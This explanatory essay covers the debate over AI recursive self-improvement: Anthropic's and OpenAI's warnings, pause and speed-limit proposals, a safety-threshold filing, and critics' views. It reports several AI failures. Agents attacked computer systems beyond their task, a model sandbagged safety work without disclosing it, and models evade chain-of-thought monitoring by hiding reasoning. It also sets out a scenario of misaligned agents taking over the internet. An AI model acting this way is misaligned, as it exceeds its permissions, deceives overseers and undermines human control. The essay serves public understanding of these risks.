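In its June report, Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) used the term more loosely for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that it was "starting to happen" across the industry. An agent that speeds up the work is enough to meet this looser definition, but the stricter one has not been met because people still direct the research.

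Either kind could make progress accelerate. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The following models would take 8 months, then 5.3, then 3.6. At that rate, any number of models could be built within three years of the start. In practice something would stop this, most likely a shortage of chips. If every model needed at least two months of training, for example, the company could not build more than six a year. Anthropic likewise expects that once AI systems build their own successors, the pace will depend on computing power and on how efficiently the systems learn to use it.

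### Three futures

In the June report, Favaro and Clark describe three ways this could go. In the first, models stop improving much, perhaps because better judgement requires a new idea, or because the industry runs short of chips or electricity. They would still expect large changes, since most organisations have barely begun to use existing models. In the first weeks of a security project called Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, faster than people could fix them. Favaro and Clark think a stall is unlikely because none of the abilities they can measure has begun to level off.

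In the second scenario, AI does most of the development work while people set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000, or even 100,000. A government could use the same capacity to watch its whole population, or to tailor manipulation to each person. Favaro and Clark say the evidence suggests AI development is heading toward this scenario.

In the third scenario, AI systems build their successors and people mostly check the results. They call this plausible, but admit they have no good intuitions about what that world would look like. Daily life might still change slowly, because more intelligence cannot shorten the decades it takes to learn a drug's long-term effects.

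The second and third futures worry the company more than a stall, because they would leave people much less time to prepare.

### How a small flaw could grow

Favaro and Clark are least certain about alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Today's models occasionally misbehave. Favaro and Clark write that in the third future, these failures could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control.

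They don't describe the steps, but this might happen because a model that builds its successor would choose the training data, decide which answers to reward and test the result. If it tends to declare tasks finished too early, it may reward the same habit in its successor and then, like Claude reviewing Claude's code, fail to notice it in testing.

In an invented example, a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 actions. If each generation multiplies that rate by 1.5, the tenth successor misbehaves in nearly 6% of its actions. If each generation multiplies it by 0.7, because better models find and fix more flaws, the rate falls to about one in 35,000. After one generation, the rates are 1.5 and 0.7 per 1,000, a difference that a small test could easily miss. Favaro and Clark allow for either outcome. They say models might solve alignment problems that people have not, or be wise enough to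 stop, but also that people may fail to build the tools needed to detect which outcome is occurring.

### A pause, on conditions

For these reasons, Anthropic says it would be good for the world to have the *option* of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Some coverage turned this into a call for a pause, as in the headline of 龙's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*.

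That condition would be hard to meet, because several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop, and each would need proof that the others had. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. Countries have solved similar problems with arms treaties, but building the inspections and trust took decades. A company could pause alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark think this would mostly change which company led.

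Nobody has built the means of verification, so the promise requires little of Anthropic for now. The company says it will help build them. Axios had reported in May that Anthropic's research agenda also included the question of how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, to test how company leaders, boards and governments would make decisions.

### Why Pachocki thinks safety work may fall behind

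Three months later, OpenAI's chief scientist gave a similar warning in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement. He doubted that safety work would keep up, because the methods for training good behaviour are fragile and the main method for checking it is getting weaker.

One of the two main ways companies train good behaviour is to reward a model for following written principles while it learns to complete tasks. This works well on average, but the model may behave badly in situations unlike those in its training. Pachocki's example is an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke the spirit of other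 things they had learned.

In the other, companies use the large body of text a model first learns from to give it good tendencies. But when a company later trains the model to achieve very hard goals, the model can learn to bend its principles to fit those goals, as people do when they make excuses.

Nobody can reliably predict how a model will act in a new situation, so companies have to watch what it does. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company rewards the result but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

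Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down. All three problems grow as models become more capable, and so does the harm a hidden intention could do. He thinks researchers may still overcome these problems.

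He asks for the companies' voluntary safety policies to become widely mandatory, so that a developer must meet them before going further. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Until then, he hopes companies will often slow down voluntarily, and he wants governments to treat international coordination as a top priority. He writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

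Yet he also writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He wants the automated researcher to help solve alignment, which means trusting AI with safety research. The OpenAI model that did worse safety work without disclosing it shows the risk.

### Anthropic meets its own threshold

Amodei published his essay within a week of Pachocki's. He wanted to slow down because the Hugging Face incident had alarmed him and because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly by helping to build the next AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as the one in that incident but more capable could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

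Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this on its own. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits, and their governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

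In November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording developed. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

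The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. Under the policy, the doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it. A model that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold. Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to being able to replace them.

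Counting expectations makes sense because the research behind benchmark scores is over by the time the scores show a faster pace. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, because the filing doesn't give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and Anthropic redacted the forecasts for future models from METR's November assessment.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company plans to record its critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and do more security research and alignment testing. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

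### Speed limits and ceilings

Later that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law, including a speed limit on self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself.

If a company had to wait 60 to 90 days before handing work over to a much stronger model, it could do so at most four to six times a year, however fast the models worked. A 14-day wait would allow 26 handovers a year. Either limit would barely affect a company that develops one much stronger model a year, especially since older models could keep working during the wait. The limits would matter a great deal if such models began to arrive every few weeks.

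Amodei still opposes a pause. He thinks it is infeasible, would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would hold back great benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how capable AI becomes, rather than how quickly one model can help build another. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 23 November that Pachocki wanted to use perplexity as the shared measure. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) said companies would need safeguards before each increase in capability. But a company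 that had reached a limit measured by perplexity could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, because perplexity does not reflect those gains.

The American government has taken up some of this. Amodei credits the White House with an accord that advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators, and with a hotline to China for reporting incidents. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* in the conservative magazine National Review, wrote that his proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

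### Is directed coding anything like self-improvement?

Sceptics can accept all the coding figures and still reject the warning, because an agent can write all the code somebody asks for without choosing a goal. Most of the evidence on research judgement supports this objection, since models remain weaker at choosing questions and deciding which results to trust. Progress could also stall before they catch up.

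Anthropic concedes the point but answers that the danger starts earlier. If models improve twice as fast, a company has half as long to test each advance before the next, even if people choose every step. The sceptics' objection is a strong argument against the claim that models are "building themselves", but a much weaker one against the worry about speed.

### Who gains from the warning?

A warning that a product may soon build its own successor also promotes the product. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. Anthropic itself is selling about 801 million of them, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

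In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic wanted to slow the AI race but was winning it and preparing to sell shares. He agrees with Amodei that an uncontrolled commercial race is dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. According to 龙, critics accused Anthropic after the June report of exaggerating the risks to hold back competitors, especially those that release open models.

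The share offering gives Anthropic a reason to exaggerate how close self-improvement is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop" (self-improvement) as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. He also finds that the filing plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. That would be odd if Anthropic were using fear to sell shares. Companies can also be sued for misleading investors, so the threshold statement carries more weight than a remark in an interview.

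龙 reports a less cynical explanation from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. An AI company is made up of people with different motives, including marketers, lawyers, researchers who want to build the next model, and people who sincerely fear the future. The warnings could be sincere and also help to sell shares.

### Who gains from the rules?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, thinks the companies should ensure that their own products are safe. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said the companies could slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability should discipline them rather than a system of government approvals. In December, Axios reported that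 he had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control.

There are good reasons for his suspicion. A team of outside evaluators costing $20 million a year would be a trivial expense for Anthropic but could ruin a startup with $50 million in the bank. If every company has to wait equally long between models, the leader also stays ahead. A draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in the autumn would have overridden a good deal of state law, so much that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than no law at all.

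Amodei's November proposals are harder to explain as self-protection. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from liability. A speed limit that applied only to the strongest models would also hold back the leaders most and let others catch up. Whether the rules favour Anthropic depends largely on which companies they cover.

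Sacks's suggestion that companies simply slow down is harder to answer, because OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's 14-day wait show that they can. But if one company paused for long, another would take the lead, and Amodei says some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

Amodei wants regulation as well as liability lawsuits. Lawsuits come after the harm, and a company can pay only what it has. The internet takeover he fears would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds in October at $131 billion, more than most developers could hope to have.

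Mowshowitz complains that the companies are doing too little. Amodei argues that by leading the field responsibly, Anthropic pushes its competitors to become more responsible too. Mowshowitz replies that this also pushes them to race towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". He also says Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small.
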